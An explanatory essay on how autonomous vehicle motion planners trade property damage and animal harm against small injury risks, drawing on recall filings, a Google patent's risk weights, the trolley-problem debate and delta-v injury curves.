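# How autonomous vehicles should weigh property damage and animal harm against small risks of injury

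## Everyday driving choices that set damage against injury

An autonomous vehicle is a vehicle whose software does all the driving within its permitted conditions, with no human expected to take over. Driving in ordinary traffic often involves choosing between some damage to a car, an object or an animal and a slightly higher chance that a person gets hurt. Human drivers make this choice by reflex, but for an autonomous vehicle someone has to decide beforehand how much one kind of harm counts against the other and write that into the software.

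Suppose a fallen barrier lies in a car's lane. The car can hit the barrier, causing $5,000 of damage and no injuries, or brake hard, with a 2% chance that a vehicle behind runs into it. That collision would cause $4,000 of damage, with a 20% chance of one minor injury and a 2% chance of one moderate injury. These figures are illustrative. "Minor" and "moderate" are levels 1 and 2 on the MAIS scale, which grades a person's worst injury from 0 (none) to 6 (maximum, which analysts treat as fatal).

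| Option | Average property damage | Chance of a MAIS 1 injury | Chance of a MAIS 2 injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the barrier | $5,000 | none | none |
| Brake hard | $80 (2% of $4,000) | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |

Braking saves $4,920 on average but adds a small chance that somebody gets hurt. Whether the saving justifies that risk depends on how many dollars an injury should count for, which cannot be determined from the table.

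Both branches have counterparts on American roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), the recall notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists sixteen of these collisions, none involving an injury. Waymo attributed them to the way its software detected or responded to the objects, so they are not evidence that the software was designed to accept property damage in order to avoid injury.

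NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) counted 7,632 hard-braking events by vehicles of Cruise, another robotaxi company, whether or not the braking was appropriate. Cruise vehicles contributed to 10 crashes, four of which caused injury. All four involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a car body around them, such as a pedestrian or a motorcyclist. Ten crashes in 7,632 events is about one in 760, far below the 2% in the barrier example, though the count presumably includes many stops with nobody close behind.

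### How the software picks a path

The motion planner is the part of the driving software that chooses among possible paths and speeds. It scores each option on a common scale, using a formula called a cost function, and picks the one with the lowest score. The formula contains weights, which are numbers that set how much one kind of harm counts against another. Since nobody can know in advance how a manoeuvre will turn out, the score has to be based on expected cost, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its cost, added up over all outcomes. The $80 in the table is an expected cost for property damage alone.

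Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, borrows a fuller example from a Google patent. A car waits behind a large truck that hides the traffic signal, and moving into the left lane would give it a better view. Each risk of moving is scored by multiplying its magnitude by its probability. A collision with a vehicle approaching from behind in that lane has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03%, so it adds 3 points. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 but a probability of 0.001%, so it adds 1. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so it also adds 1. The patent's three other small risks bring the total to 8 points, plus 50 if the car means to turn right at the light, because changing lanes would interfere with the turn. The car should change lanes only if a view of the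 signal is worth more than the total. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples. Still, they give a slightly worse camera view the same weight as a remote chance of hitting a person, and any common scale will produce equivalences of that sort.

Engineers do not always write such a formula explicitly. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) describes systems that learn from reward or cost signals over many trials. The system chooses an action based on partial information, observes the result and chooses again. Engineers still need weights for these systems, because they must specify what counts as a good result before the system can learn to produce it.

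### Four more routine cases

Suppose a squirrel runs out while a van follows close behind. The choice is like the one in the barrier example, with an animal's life in place of a repair bill. Braking moves the risk to whoever is behind, and that person may be more exposed than anyone in the car. According to a chronology that the robotaxi company Zoox gave NHTSA, one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it in Las Vegas in April 2024, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit the test vehicle. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injury.

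On a narrow street with parked cars on one side and a cyclist on the other, an autonomous vehicle can either pass close to the cyclist or keep so near the parked cars that it will probably scrape one. The property damage is likely and falls on an absent owner, while injury to the cyclist is unlikely but could be grave.

A car's position in its lane can shift risk from one road user to another. Goodall describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. A planner that keeps total expected harm low would edge away from the truck and toward the small car, since a collision with the small car would presumably be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would then have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and none of them would have agreed to it. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026),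 the planner that balanced the risks of all road users reduced overall traffic risk the most, by putting its own vehicle at slightly higher risk.

An object on the road may be only a bag. Stopping for a bag risks a collision from behind for no benefit, but driving into something solid may wreck the car or hurt its passengers. The planner has to act on the probability that the object is harmless. One fault Cruise listed in its recall was braking in error for "a perceived risk ahead".

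### How these cases differ from trolley problems

Public discussion of driverless cars has mostly started from dilemmas about who should die, rather than from everyday driving choices. In the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, a child runs in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its occupant.

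In that story everyone knows the outcome of each action, but a planner has to combine uncertain estimates. Goodall imagines a car that estimates a 90% chance that it has seen a pedestrian on the sidewalk, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. If the 70% applies only when the pedestrian is real, the chance that someone will run out is 63%. The chance that another vehicle is in the way of a swerve is 2%.

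A car also has more than two options. It can brake a little or a lot, shift half a metre, wait behind the cyclist, or begin one manoeuvre and revise it as the view improves. Even at the tunnel, as Goodall points out, the car could swerve as far as the wall allows in case the child moves.

The stakes are usually low. Zoox told NHTSA that its braking faults were not a defect, because the harm was slight and the circumstances were rare. It still filed a recall "in light of NHTSA's position".

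These low-stakes choices matter because they are repeated so often. Suppose a certain way of passing cyclists carries a one-in-a-million risk of injury. Someone who does it once can reasonably ignore that risk. But if a fleet running the same software does it ten million times, the expected number of injuries is 10, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. Ten million is realistic. Waymo reported in 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, so a situation that arises once every ten miles would occur ten million times in about 25 weeks.

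A single human driver never gets near such totals. Waymo equates its first 270 million driverless miles with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, which works out to less than 900,000 miles per lifetime. A person who met the same situation every ten miles would face it at most 90,000 times and have roughly a 9% chance of ever causing an injury that way. The fleet would already be expected to have caused 27 injuries. It is also growing, and Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wants five times its present 4,000 or so vehicles.

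By the same arithmetic, ten thousand fallen barriers would mean $50 million of damage and no injuries without hard braking. With hard braking, they would mean about 200 collisions, $800,000 of damage, 40 minor injuries and 4 moderate ones. A company that chose hard braking could hardly blame the injuries on bad luck, even if its fleet were much safer than human drivers overall. In Waymo's own comparison, for example, its fleet had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

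Mistakes also repeat across a fleet. On a single day in May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026), the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

### The dispute over trolley cases

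Goodall thinks that research on the ethics of autonomous vehicles can start with the trolley problem but should not end there. Such cases can expose flaws in simple rules. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, a rule that maximises safety will always choose to hit the one with the helmet, which many people would find unfair. But treating the trolley problem as the whole subject lets critics dismiss the subject on the grounds that almost no driver ever faces such a choice. Drivers also make moral choices without noticing them. A driver who steers around a jaywalker, for example, may accept a slight risk to herself to protect a stranger. Following distance, lane position and the gap left around a pedestrian all carry some risk of a crash, and once software sets them, any imbalance in that risk leads to an imbalance in actual crashes.

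Goodall's alternative is risk management, which scores outcomes by magnitude and probability, as in the Google patent. Investigators could retrace the calculation after a crash, the public could have the magnitudes adjusted, and the method always produces a recommended action, which a set of ranked rules may not. Goodall also acknowledges defects. Besides the freeway example, he describes a car that keeps a longer distance behind vehicles known to inflict heavy damage. Those are mostly the heavier ones, so crashes could shift toward small, cheap cars and, if poorer people mostly own them, toward poorer people. Goodall's argument establishes that routine driving has moral content even if no car ever has to choose whom to kill. He does not specify what the magnitudes should be, and the two examples show that risk can be low in total but unfairly distributed.

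The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, went further in a 2018 paper and a shorter piece for The Conversation. Himmelreich observes that no car moving faster than walking pace is certain to stop for a child who runs out at the last second, yet nobody would accept walking pace everywhere. Choosing a speed at a crosswalk therefore means deciding how much safety to give up for mobility. Engineers now make that decision for every car at once, so, in Himmelreich's words, "Algorithms become policy." They can't avoid the decision by having the software imitate people, either. Researchers in Portland found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that the black pedestrians waited a third longer. Later work, such as *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday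 Scenarios* (2025), builds on Himmelreich's cases of a crosswalk with limited visibility and a left turn across oncoming traffic. Himmelreich's point about policy seems right, and it makes choosing the weights a public matter as well as a technical one. The further claim that extreme cases are "a distraction" needs more support, and is the one that drew a reply.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers four objections that Himmelreich and others had raised. One is that trolley cases will not happen, because a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma, and a car fast enough to face one is unlikely to have the control to choose. Keeling grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it matters. Invented cases can be useful in the same way as the Ideal Gas Law, which describes how pressure, volume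 and temperature are related in many real gases even though no gas is ideal. An invented case can isolate one feature of an action and show whether it makes a moral difference. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd, and a car could save the crowd by ramming and killing the rider. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram the rider. Keeling presumes that most people would allow the car simply to brake, so something else must matter too, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

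The objection to trolley cases most relevant to routine driving is that they leave out risk. Keeling replies with the standard model of choice under risk. For each available action, the car multiplies its degree of belief in each possible state of the world by the moral value of what the action would lead to in that state, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest sum, which is expected cost with the sign reversed. Trolley cases help to settle the moral values, though not the degrees of belief, and a planner needs those values whether or not outcomes are certain.

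Two objections to using trolley cases remain. The first is that they suit software that follows explicit rules, while engineers increasingly use neural networks. Keeling calls this objection decisive against any attempt to turn answers to trolley cases directly into instructions for collisions, but thinks designers can still use the cases to learn what matters morally. The second is that trolley cases are used to find a moral answer when a divided society needs a political compromise. Keeling agrees that the public must be able to accept the result but denies that acceptance is enough, since a society could agree on immoral principles.

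Keeling successfully defends trolley cases against the claim that they are irrelevant, but they are less useful than their popularity suggests. They can help to decide what belongs in a cost function, but they help much less with the complaint of the small-car drivers on Goodall's freeway, most of whom will never be hit and who object to carrying extra risk for someone else's benefit. Keeling's model could count that as a cost by including the shift of risk in the description of the outcome, but a case in which everyone knows who will die doesn't show how large the cost should be. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call regular traffic "a continuous trolley problem" because a car is always distributing risk among road users, and they deny that a simple rule such as hitting the brakes can avoid it.

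Survey answers to trolley cases are an even weaker guide to weights. The results changed when Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues added time pressure and a third option (*Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, 2023).

In the barrier example, a trolley-style comparison might show whether an injury counts for less when another driver runs into the braking car than when the car itself does the hitting. It could not show whether the 2% estimate for that collision is accurate, or whether $4,920 is worth a 1-in-250 chance of a minor injury and a 1-in-2,500 chance of a moderate one.

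## Damage scores and risk weights in existing driving software

Inventors have already written down weights of this kind, and at least one company has used a score resembling them on public roads. The fullest published set is in the Google patent *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015), from which Goodall took the example of the car behind the truck. The patent lists seven bad events that could follow if the car changes lanes to see the traffic light. The last column below, which is not in the patent, shows how likely each event would have to be to count as much as the certainty that the lane change will disrupt the car's route.

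| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty | Probability that weighs as much as one spoiled route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 0.05% |
| Collision with an oncoming vehicle | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 0.25% |
| Collision with a vehicle from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | 0.5% |
| Collision with the large truck | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 1% |
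| Spoiling a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 | 100% |
| Losing the camera's current view | 10 | 10% | 1 | none |
| Losing another sensor's current view | 2 | 25% | 0.5 | none |

A collision with an oncoming vehicle counts twice as much as one with a vehicle coming from behind. A collision with the truck has the lowest magnitude of any, presumably because the truck is stopped at the light and could not hit the car very hard.

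Teller and Lombrozo weigh these penalties against the value of the information. Knowing the state of the light is worth 100 points. The car has a 60% chance of reading it correctly from behind the truck and a 90% chance from the next lane, so moving gains 30 points. Subtracting the 8 points of risk leaves 22, which is above the patent's threshold of 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car needs to turn right, the possibility of missing the turn adds 50 points to the penalty, more than six times the total for all the crash and sensor risks. The penalty rises to 58, the score falls to minus 28, and the car stays in its lane.

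The table also implies how much risk of injury is acceptable to avoid an inconvenience. Dividing 50 by 100,000 gives 0.0005, so the certainty of a spoiled route counts the same as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. A planner with these weights would make the turn at any lower risk. If a fleet made ten thousand such turns at exactly 1 in 2,000, it would hit five pedestrians on average. Few people would approve the tradeoff if it were put that way, and Teller and Lombrozo never state the rate.

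The patent gives its figures "for illustrative purposes", and the probabilities vary from one passage to another. In an earlier passage, the chance of hitting a pedestrian is 0.1% in the lane by the curb and 0.07% in the lane nearer the middle. With a magnitude of 100,000, those risks come to 100 points and 70 points. A car in the curb lane that counts all the risk in the other lane would have 70 points against moving and stay where it is. But the patent also allows the car to count only the difference between the lanes, and then the same weights favor moving, because it cuts the risk by 30 points.

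The table gives each collision a single magnitude that combines property damage and injury, so nobody can work out from it how much damage would offset an injury. It also does not show that any car ever used these numbers. Google's interest in the method did last, since Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, owns a later patent with the same title (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022).

### The utility pole in Phoenix

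On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car on its way to a passenger pulled over in an alley in Phoenix and hit a wooden utility pole. The Robot Report, a trade publication, put the speed at 8 mph and noted that the poles stood level with the road, with no curb in front of them. The crash damaged the car and hurt nobody. Waymo recalled the software of 672 vehicles. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company listed four conditions, all of which had to hold for such a collision:

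1. The pole, or a similar permanent object, was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system had assigned the object "a low damage score".
3. The object lay in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. Nothing else stood near the pole that the software would react to and avoid.

Waymo released a software update that improved the response to poles and similar objects, and a map update that added a hard road edge around them. Every affected car had both updates by June 6.

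The damage score is the closest thing to a working weight in Waymo's recall filings. Waymo did not define it there, and Gizmodo noted that the company did not elaborate in its press statement. The score might measure harm to the car, the object, people or all of them. Software needs something like it to treat a plastic bag differently from a solid object. The other three conditions suggest that a low score alone was not enough to cause a crash. A road edge on the map or a parked car beside the pole would have kept the vehicle away. The alley had neither, so the error in the score led to a crash.

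*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on a blog about the safety of autonomous vehicles, offers a simpler explanation. It suggests that the software recognised the pole correctly but that an entry somewhere marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit, which would make the map change only a workaround. The blogger admits to speculating about the mechanism. Waymo's filing only partly supports this explanation. The company wrote that the new map would meet its own specifications near poles, which implies that the old one did not, and nothing in the filing shows that every utility pole had the same low score. The post also criticises Waymo for missing the error in review, simulation and road testing, and finding it through a crash. That criticism is harder to answer because it applies whichever explanation is right.

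### Weights that engineers write

In a planner with hand-set penalties, engineers list what the car should avoid, such as collisions, small gaps, hard braking and delay, and give each a weight. They then test the planner in simulation and on the road, lowering one weight if the car brakes for shadows and raising another if it passes cyclists too closely. After years of such corrections, the ratio between two weights may reflect complaints about the ride more than anyone's judgment of how much an injury should count.

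Sometimes the weight is a ranking of two aims. Waymo's cars had features that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The remedy stopped the software from ranking clearing the way above staying stopped.

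The features had caused no such trouble before August. The new predictions raised the estimated chance that the car was blocking the bus, which was enough to expose a bad ranking that had probably been there all along. An engineer checking only the weights could have missed it. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's corrective update failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo had installed it.

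Waymo also changed how its software ranks hazards after its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring of 2026. The remedy in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gave construction zones more priority over other freeway hazards, improved the software's ability to recognise them and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none with a collision or injury. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles and took them off freeways while it worked on another remedy. A higher weight on construction zones doesn't help a car that fails to detect one, and Waymo has not made public whether the weighting or the detection failed this time.

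### Weights that come from training

A planner can also learn from recordings of human driving. Training adjusts the network until its choices resemble those of the recorded drivers. Nobody enters a figure for a scraped door or an injured cyclist, but the planner's choices still imply how much weight it gives to different harms. For example, if the drivers usually swing into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle, the network will learn to do the same, accepting a small risk of a head-on collision for a drier, smoother ride.

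The example of choosing between the puddle and the oncoming lane comes from Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work. Tesla uses a single "end-to-end" network, which turns camera images into driving commands without separate stages for perception and planning. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy wrote that driverless cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that training on human data aligns their values with people's. He used a trolley-problem example again in a 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*.

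Training on recordings of human drivers is a reasonable way to pick up judgements that are hard to write down, such as whether an animal by the road is about to cross. But drivers are often impatient or careless, and the network learns from what they do. A network trained on the Portland drivers who were less willing to stop for black pedestrians could learn to do the same. Crashes are also rare in ordinary driving, so the recordings contain few cases in which somebody had to choose between hitting a barrier and being hit from behind. And Tesla trains only on the samples it considers most valuable from what its cars record. This selection also sets weights, even though nobody enters a number. If engineers drop the clips in which drivers squeeze past cyclists, the network will leave cyclists more room.

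Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the company's driverless mileage now far exceeds the recordings of manual driving it once relied on heavily. A fleet that learns from its own driving will tend to keep whatever weights it has unless something corrects them. At Waymo, much of the correction comes from the Critic, an AI system that flags poor behaviour on the road. Waymo then generates better alternatives for the software to learn from. The software also practises in simulation, where it receives "rewards or penalties". The sizes of these rewards and penalties are weights too, even if they never appear in the software on board.

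Waymo tunes its Critic to catch faults ranging from unsafe or illegal driving to uncomfortable braking, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Unless safety always comes first, someone has to decide how much extra comfort justifies a given increase in risk. The same document recommends using data rather than "brittle human priors" to determine what is relevant, but tuning a Critic reintroduces some human priors.

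People can also supply weights by comparing outcomes. Vanhoucke's Waymo slide presentation, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, warns that a model trained on an incomplete or badly specified objective may become a safety hazard. It shows users ranking a model's outputs so that further training can better match their preferences. Someone who repeatedly ranks scraping a parked car as better than passing close to a cyclist gives the model information about how they weigh property damage against the risk of injury, without having to put a price on either.

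At Waymo, a separate validation layer checks each path the learned planner proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or "risks a collision". Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, defended this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate. The layer cannot remove the need for weights, though. Both options in the barrier example risk a collision, so the layer needs a threshold for how much risk is too much, or it would block both.

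### Recovering a weight from behaviour

An investigator can estimate an unwritten weight from what the car does. In the barrier example, whose figures are illustrative, hitting the barrier costs $5,000. Suppose a minor injury has a weight of M dollars and, for simplicity, a moderate injury counts ten times as much. Braking then costs $80 in expected damage, plus M/250 for the chance of a minor injury and 10M/2,500 for the chance of a moderate one, or $80 + 0.008M in total. The two options are equal when M is $615,000. Braking therefore implies a lower weight than that, and hitting the barrier implies a higher one.

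One choice gives only an upper or a lower limit on M, but a tester with a simulator can change the scene and run it again. If the car brakes when hitting the barrier would do $5,000 of damage, but hits it when the damage would be $1,000, M lies between $115,000 and $615,000. More runs narrow the range. To test the assumption about moderate injuries, the tester would need scenes with a different mix of injuries, perhaps with slower traffic behind. Researchers call the general approach inverse reinforcement learning. They collect many choices and look for the weights under which those choices would have scored best.

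The main difficulty is that behaviour depends on the software's probabilities as well as its weights. If the planner put the chance of being struck from behind at 4% instead of 2%, braking would cost $160 + 0.016M, and the options would be equal at M = $302,500. An observer who assumed 2% and saw the car hit the barrier would conclude that M was above $615,000, when it need only be above $302,500. The school-bus recall shows the same problem in practice, since the cars' behaviour changed when their predictions did.

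Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similarly puzzling case from April 2026, in which an empty car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The software evidently gave the water some weight. Without the car's internal estimates, we can't tell whether it gave too little weight to losing control in a flood, gave too much to the danger of stopping on a fast road, or estimated that the water was shallow.

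Comparing two drivers in the same situation can at least show which one gives more weight to a particular risk. Waymo (2016) described a test driver who braked for a crosswalk, and reported that its software would have braked slightly less hard and stopped a little closer to the crosswalk. That would have left less distance to the people crossing but more room for the car behind. Waymo thought the driver was right to brake and did not claim that the software would have prevented a collision.

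A learned planner's choices may not fit any single set of weights. For example, it might guard against being hit from behind more carefully by day than at night, if the drivers in its training data did. Weights estimated from daytime scenes would then be wrong for night scenes, and a tester would have to sample many kinds of scene to detect the difference.

### What the companies have not published

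Waymo described its training in more detail in December 2025, after what *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) called "a few recent deadly incidents involving pets". Neither that account nor the one from August 2026 gives the size of any reward or penalty, or the level of risk at which the validation layer blocks a path. Elluswamy's post explains where Tesla's values are supposed to come from, but Teslarati's report of it gives no rule for selecting the recordings and no measurement of the trade-offs the network has learned.

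The recall filings contain more detail, but only about failures. In the report on the utility pole, Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", as the cause. It left the same field empty for the school buses, the flooded road and the construction zones, although it explained the school-bus fault elsewhere in the form. Roff argues that engineers should have to account for the objectives they choose and the trade-offs their systems learn, because a car cannot have moral obligations. Waymo has disclosed that the damage score for the pole in Phoenix was low, but not the scale or which other objects scored as low.

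## Estimating the chance and severity of injury

To use a weight on injury, the planner must multiply it by the probability of injury. The barrier example gives the probabilities, but on a real road the planner has to estimate them in a fraction of a second.

The estimate depends on the chance of a collision, the change in speed it causes, the chance of each MAIS level at that change in speed, and the number and kind of people exposed. To get the expected number of injuries at a given level, the planner adds up each exposed person's chance of such an injury, averages that sum over the possible speed changes, and multiplies the result by the chance of a collision. Tejada and Legius, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposed a risk measure for automated vehicles to use when deciding whether to brake or change lanes.

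Engineers call the change in speed during a collision delta-v, and it can differ a good deal from the speed of impact. The Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by a British charity, gives the example of a car travelling at 40 mph. If the car hits the side of an identical stationary car, each changes speed by about 20 mph. If it hits the side of a stationary heavy truck, the car loses nearly all of its 40 mph and the truck barely moves. If it hits a pedestrian, the car hardly slows, and the pedestrian's speed changes by about 40 mph. These differences follow from the conservation of momentum. When two vehicles do not bounce apart, each one's speed change is the closing speed multiplied by the other's share of their combined mass. So if a driver runs into an equally heavy car at a closing speed of 14 mph, each car's speed changes by 7 mph.

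### An injury risk curve for rear-end crashes

Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted curves for NHTSA to a national sample of American crashes from 2010 to 2015. For rear-end crashes, with D as the speed change in mph, the chance that an occupant suffers an injury of at least a given level is:

- MAIS 1 or worse: e^(−1.8199 + 0.0671D) / (1 + e^(−1.8199 + 0.0671D))
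- MAIS 2 or worse: e^(−6.1818 + 0.1482D) / (1 + e^(−6.1818 + 0.1482D))

The chance that the worst injury is exactly MAIS 1 is the chance of MAIS 1 or higher minus the chance of MAIS 2 or higher. At 7 mph the formulas give 20.6% and 0.6%, so the chance of a minor injury is 20.0%. Wang's other formulas give the chances for the remaining levels.

| Speed change | MAIS 1 (minor) | MAIS 2 (moderate) | MAIS 3 (serious) or worse |
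|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mph | 13.7% | 0.17% | 0.03% |
| 5 mph | 18.0% | 0.35% | 0.08% |
| 7 mph | 20.0% | 0.47% | 0.11% |
| 10 mph | 23.2% | 0.71% | 0.19% |
| 18 mph | 32.3% | 2.08% | 0.81% |
| 30 mph | 39.8% | 8.41% | 6.58% |

The chance of a minor injury rises slowly with speed, while the chance of a serious one rises more than two-hundredfold between the top and bottom rows. The illustrative figures in the barrier example don't match any single row. On Wang's curve, a 20% chance of a minor injury corresponds to a speed change of 7 mph, but a 2% chance of a moderate one corresponds to 17 or 18 mph, so the example overstates the chance of moderate injury in a light collision.

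These percentages are for one occupant, whereas those in the example are for a whole collision. If a lone driver runs into an empty robotaxi at 7 mph, one person is at risk and the expected number of minor injuries is 0.2. If two cars with four people in each collide at that speed, the expected number is 1.6. A planner that ignores how many people are on board will therefore brake equally readily in both cases.

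In the table's first row, the formula gives about one chance in seven of some injury at a speed change of zero, which should injure nobody. The sample includes only crashes after which at least one vehicle needed towing, so it leaves out minor bumps where both vehicles could be driven away. Wang also dropped 59% of the occupants in rear-end crashes, mostly because their injury level or speed change was missing, and the survey recorded injuries only for people in vehicles up to ten years old. The curve is most useful for comparing moderate collisions with one another, and it is least reliable for the gentle ones that a planner might accept.

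The risk of injury also depends on the direction of impact. In Wang's curve for frontal crashes, a 7 mph change in velocity brings a 27% chance of a minor injury and a 1.6% chance of a moderate one. The barrier example assumes that hitting the barrier hurts nobody, which is reasonable for a light barrier or an empty car but not for an obstacle that slows an occupied car sharply. In *An omni-directional model of injury risk in planar crashes*, McMurry, Cormier and colleagues developed a single model for impacts from any direction because developers of automated driving have to compare many kinds of collisions.

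### Motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians

Vulnerable road users usually change speed more than car occupants in the same collision. If a motorcycle and its rider weigh 300 kg together and run into the back of a 2,100 kg car at a closing speed of 16 mph, the motorcycle's speed changes by 14 mph and the car's by only 2 mph. The rider may then hit the car or the road, which the calculation leaves out.

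Pedestrians and cyclists are also more fragile than car occupants at any given speed change. *The relationship between road traffic collision dynamics and traumatic brain injury pathology* (Baker, Martin and colleagues, 2022) analysed 2,065 British collisions. In its data, pedestrians and cyclists were six times more likely than car occupants to suffer a moderate or severe brain injury, after allowing for speed change. The main injuries tracked, such as skull fractures and bleeding around the brain, appeared in pedestrians and cyclists from a speed change of 8 km/h (5 mph), but in car occupants only from 19 km/h (12 mph). Investigators had picked mostly serious crashes for the database, so the comparison between groups is more useful than the absolute rates. The study covers only brain injuries and does not grade them on the MAIS scale.

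The safety-equipment maker Autoliv gives the speeds at which the risk of serious injury reaches 10%: 25 km/h (16 mph) for collisions between cars and pedestrians, 20 to 25 km/h for those among cars, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 55 km/h (34 mph) for head-on collisions between two cars. The Road Safety Foundation uses the same 10% threshold and recommends no more than 20 mph where cars mix with people on foot or on two wheels, and 10 mph where such people are especially numerous or vulnerable. It sets no safe speed for rear-end collisions, the kind in the barrier example, because the evidence is relatively poor, though it suggests that the safe speed is higher than for other collisions. The foundation's threshold covers only injuries of MAIS 3 or worse, but the foundation warns that even a MAIS 1 neck injury can have lasting effects.

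A planner needs to know what is behind the car as well as how close it is. A planner that used the injury-risk curve for car occupants would badly underestimate the danger of stopping hard in front of a motorcycle. Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues built a separate model for crashes between motorcycles and passenger vehicles in *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*. They note that motorcyclists accounted for 15% of American traffic deaths in 2022.

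### Why repair costs are a poor guide to injury

A planner cannot reliably estimate the risk of injury from the expected repair bill, even though damage is easier to predict and insurers have plenty of data on it. The two rise together in fast crashes, but the link is weak in slow ones. In the barrier example, the cheaper of the two collisions is the one that may injure somebody.

Repair cost is an even weaker guide to injury when the car is driverless. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* points out that minor impacts can damage these cars' expensive sensors. A broken sensor may cost thousands of dollars, but that doesn't indicate whether anyone hurt their neck. A car can also knock down a pedestrian and need hardly any repair.

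Lack of damage doesn't prove that a crash was safe either, though the remaining risk is disputed. Insurers often contest injury claims by arguing that a slow crash exerts no more force on the body than sitting down in a chair. Nolet, Nordhoff and colleagues (2021) reject this argument in *Is Acceleration a Valid Proxy for Injury Risk*. They pooled 408 rear-impact tests on volunteers, with an average speed change of 6.4 km/h (4 mph), and found that volunteers reported symptoms after 37.5% of them. They also cite population studies with injury rates above 20% in crashes that did little or no damage. From two studies of real crashes with onboard recorders, they estimated a 54% risk of neck injury at 11 km/h (about 7 mph).

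Wang's curve gives a 20.6% chance of an injury of any kind at 7 mph. Part of the gap between this and Nolet and colleagues' estimate must come from definitions, since they counted neck complaints of every grade, and part may come from their sample of only 114 people. Their volunteer tests are no more reliable as a basis for a planner, because five in six were on men and many of the same people took part repeatedly. In those tests, the chance of symptoms at the average speed change was 71% for a 20-year-old woman and 34% for a 40-year-old man, but the real crashes showed no significant difference between the sexes. Until better data are available, developers ought to check whether a planner's choice would change if the risk of minor injury were two or three times what the curve gives.

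*A multimodal approach for assessing the risk of cervical spine injury* cites research in which speed change alone predicted neck injury poorly, and questions whether any speed is harmless for everyone. If speed change is a poor predictor, the repair bill is an even weaker one, because it only roughly indicates speed change.

### The Cruise and Zoox inquiries

NHTSA opened its inquiry into Cruise in December 2022, after three reports of vehicles rear-ending Cruise cars that had braked hard. Its Office of Defects Investigation closed the inquiry with the *ODI Resume* (2024), which reports 7,632 hard-braking events and ten crashes. The office identified the events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration.

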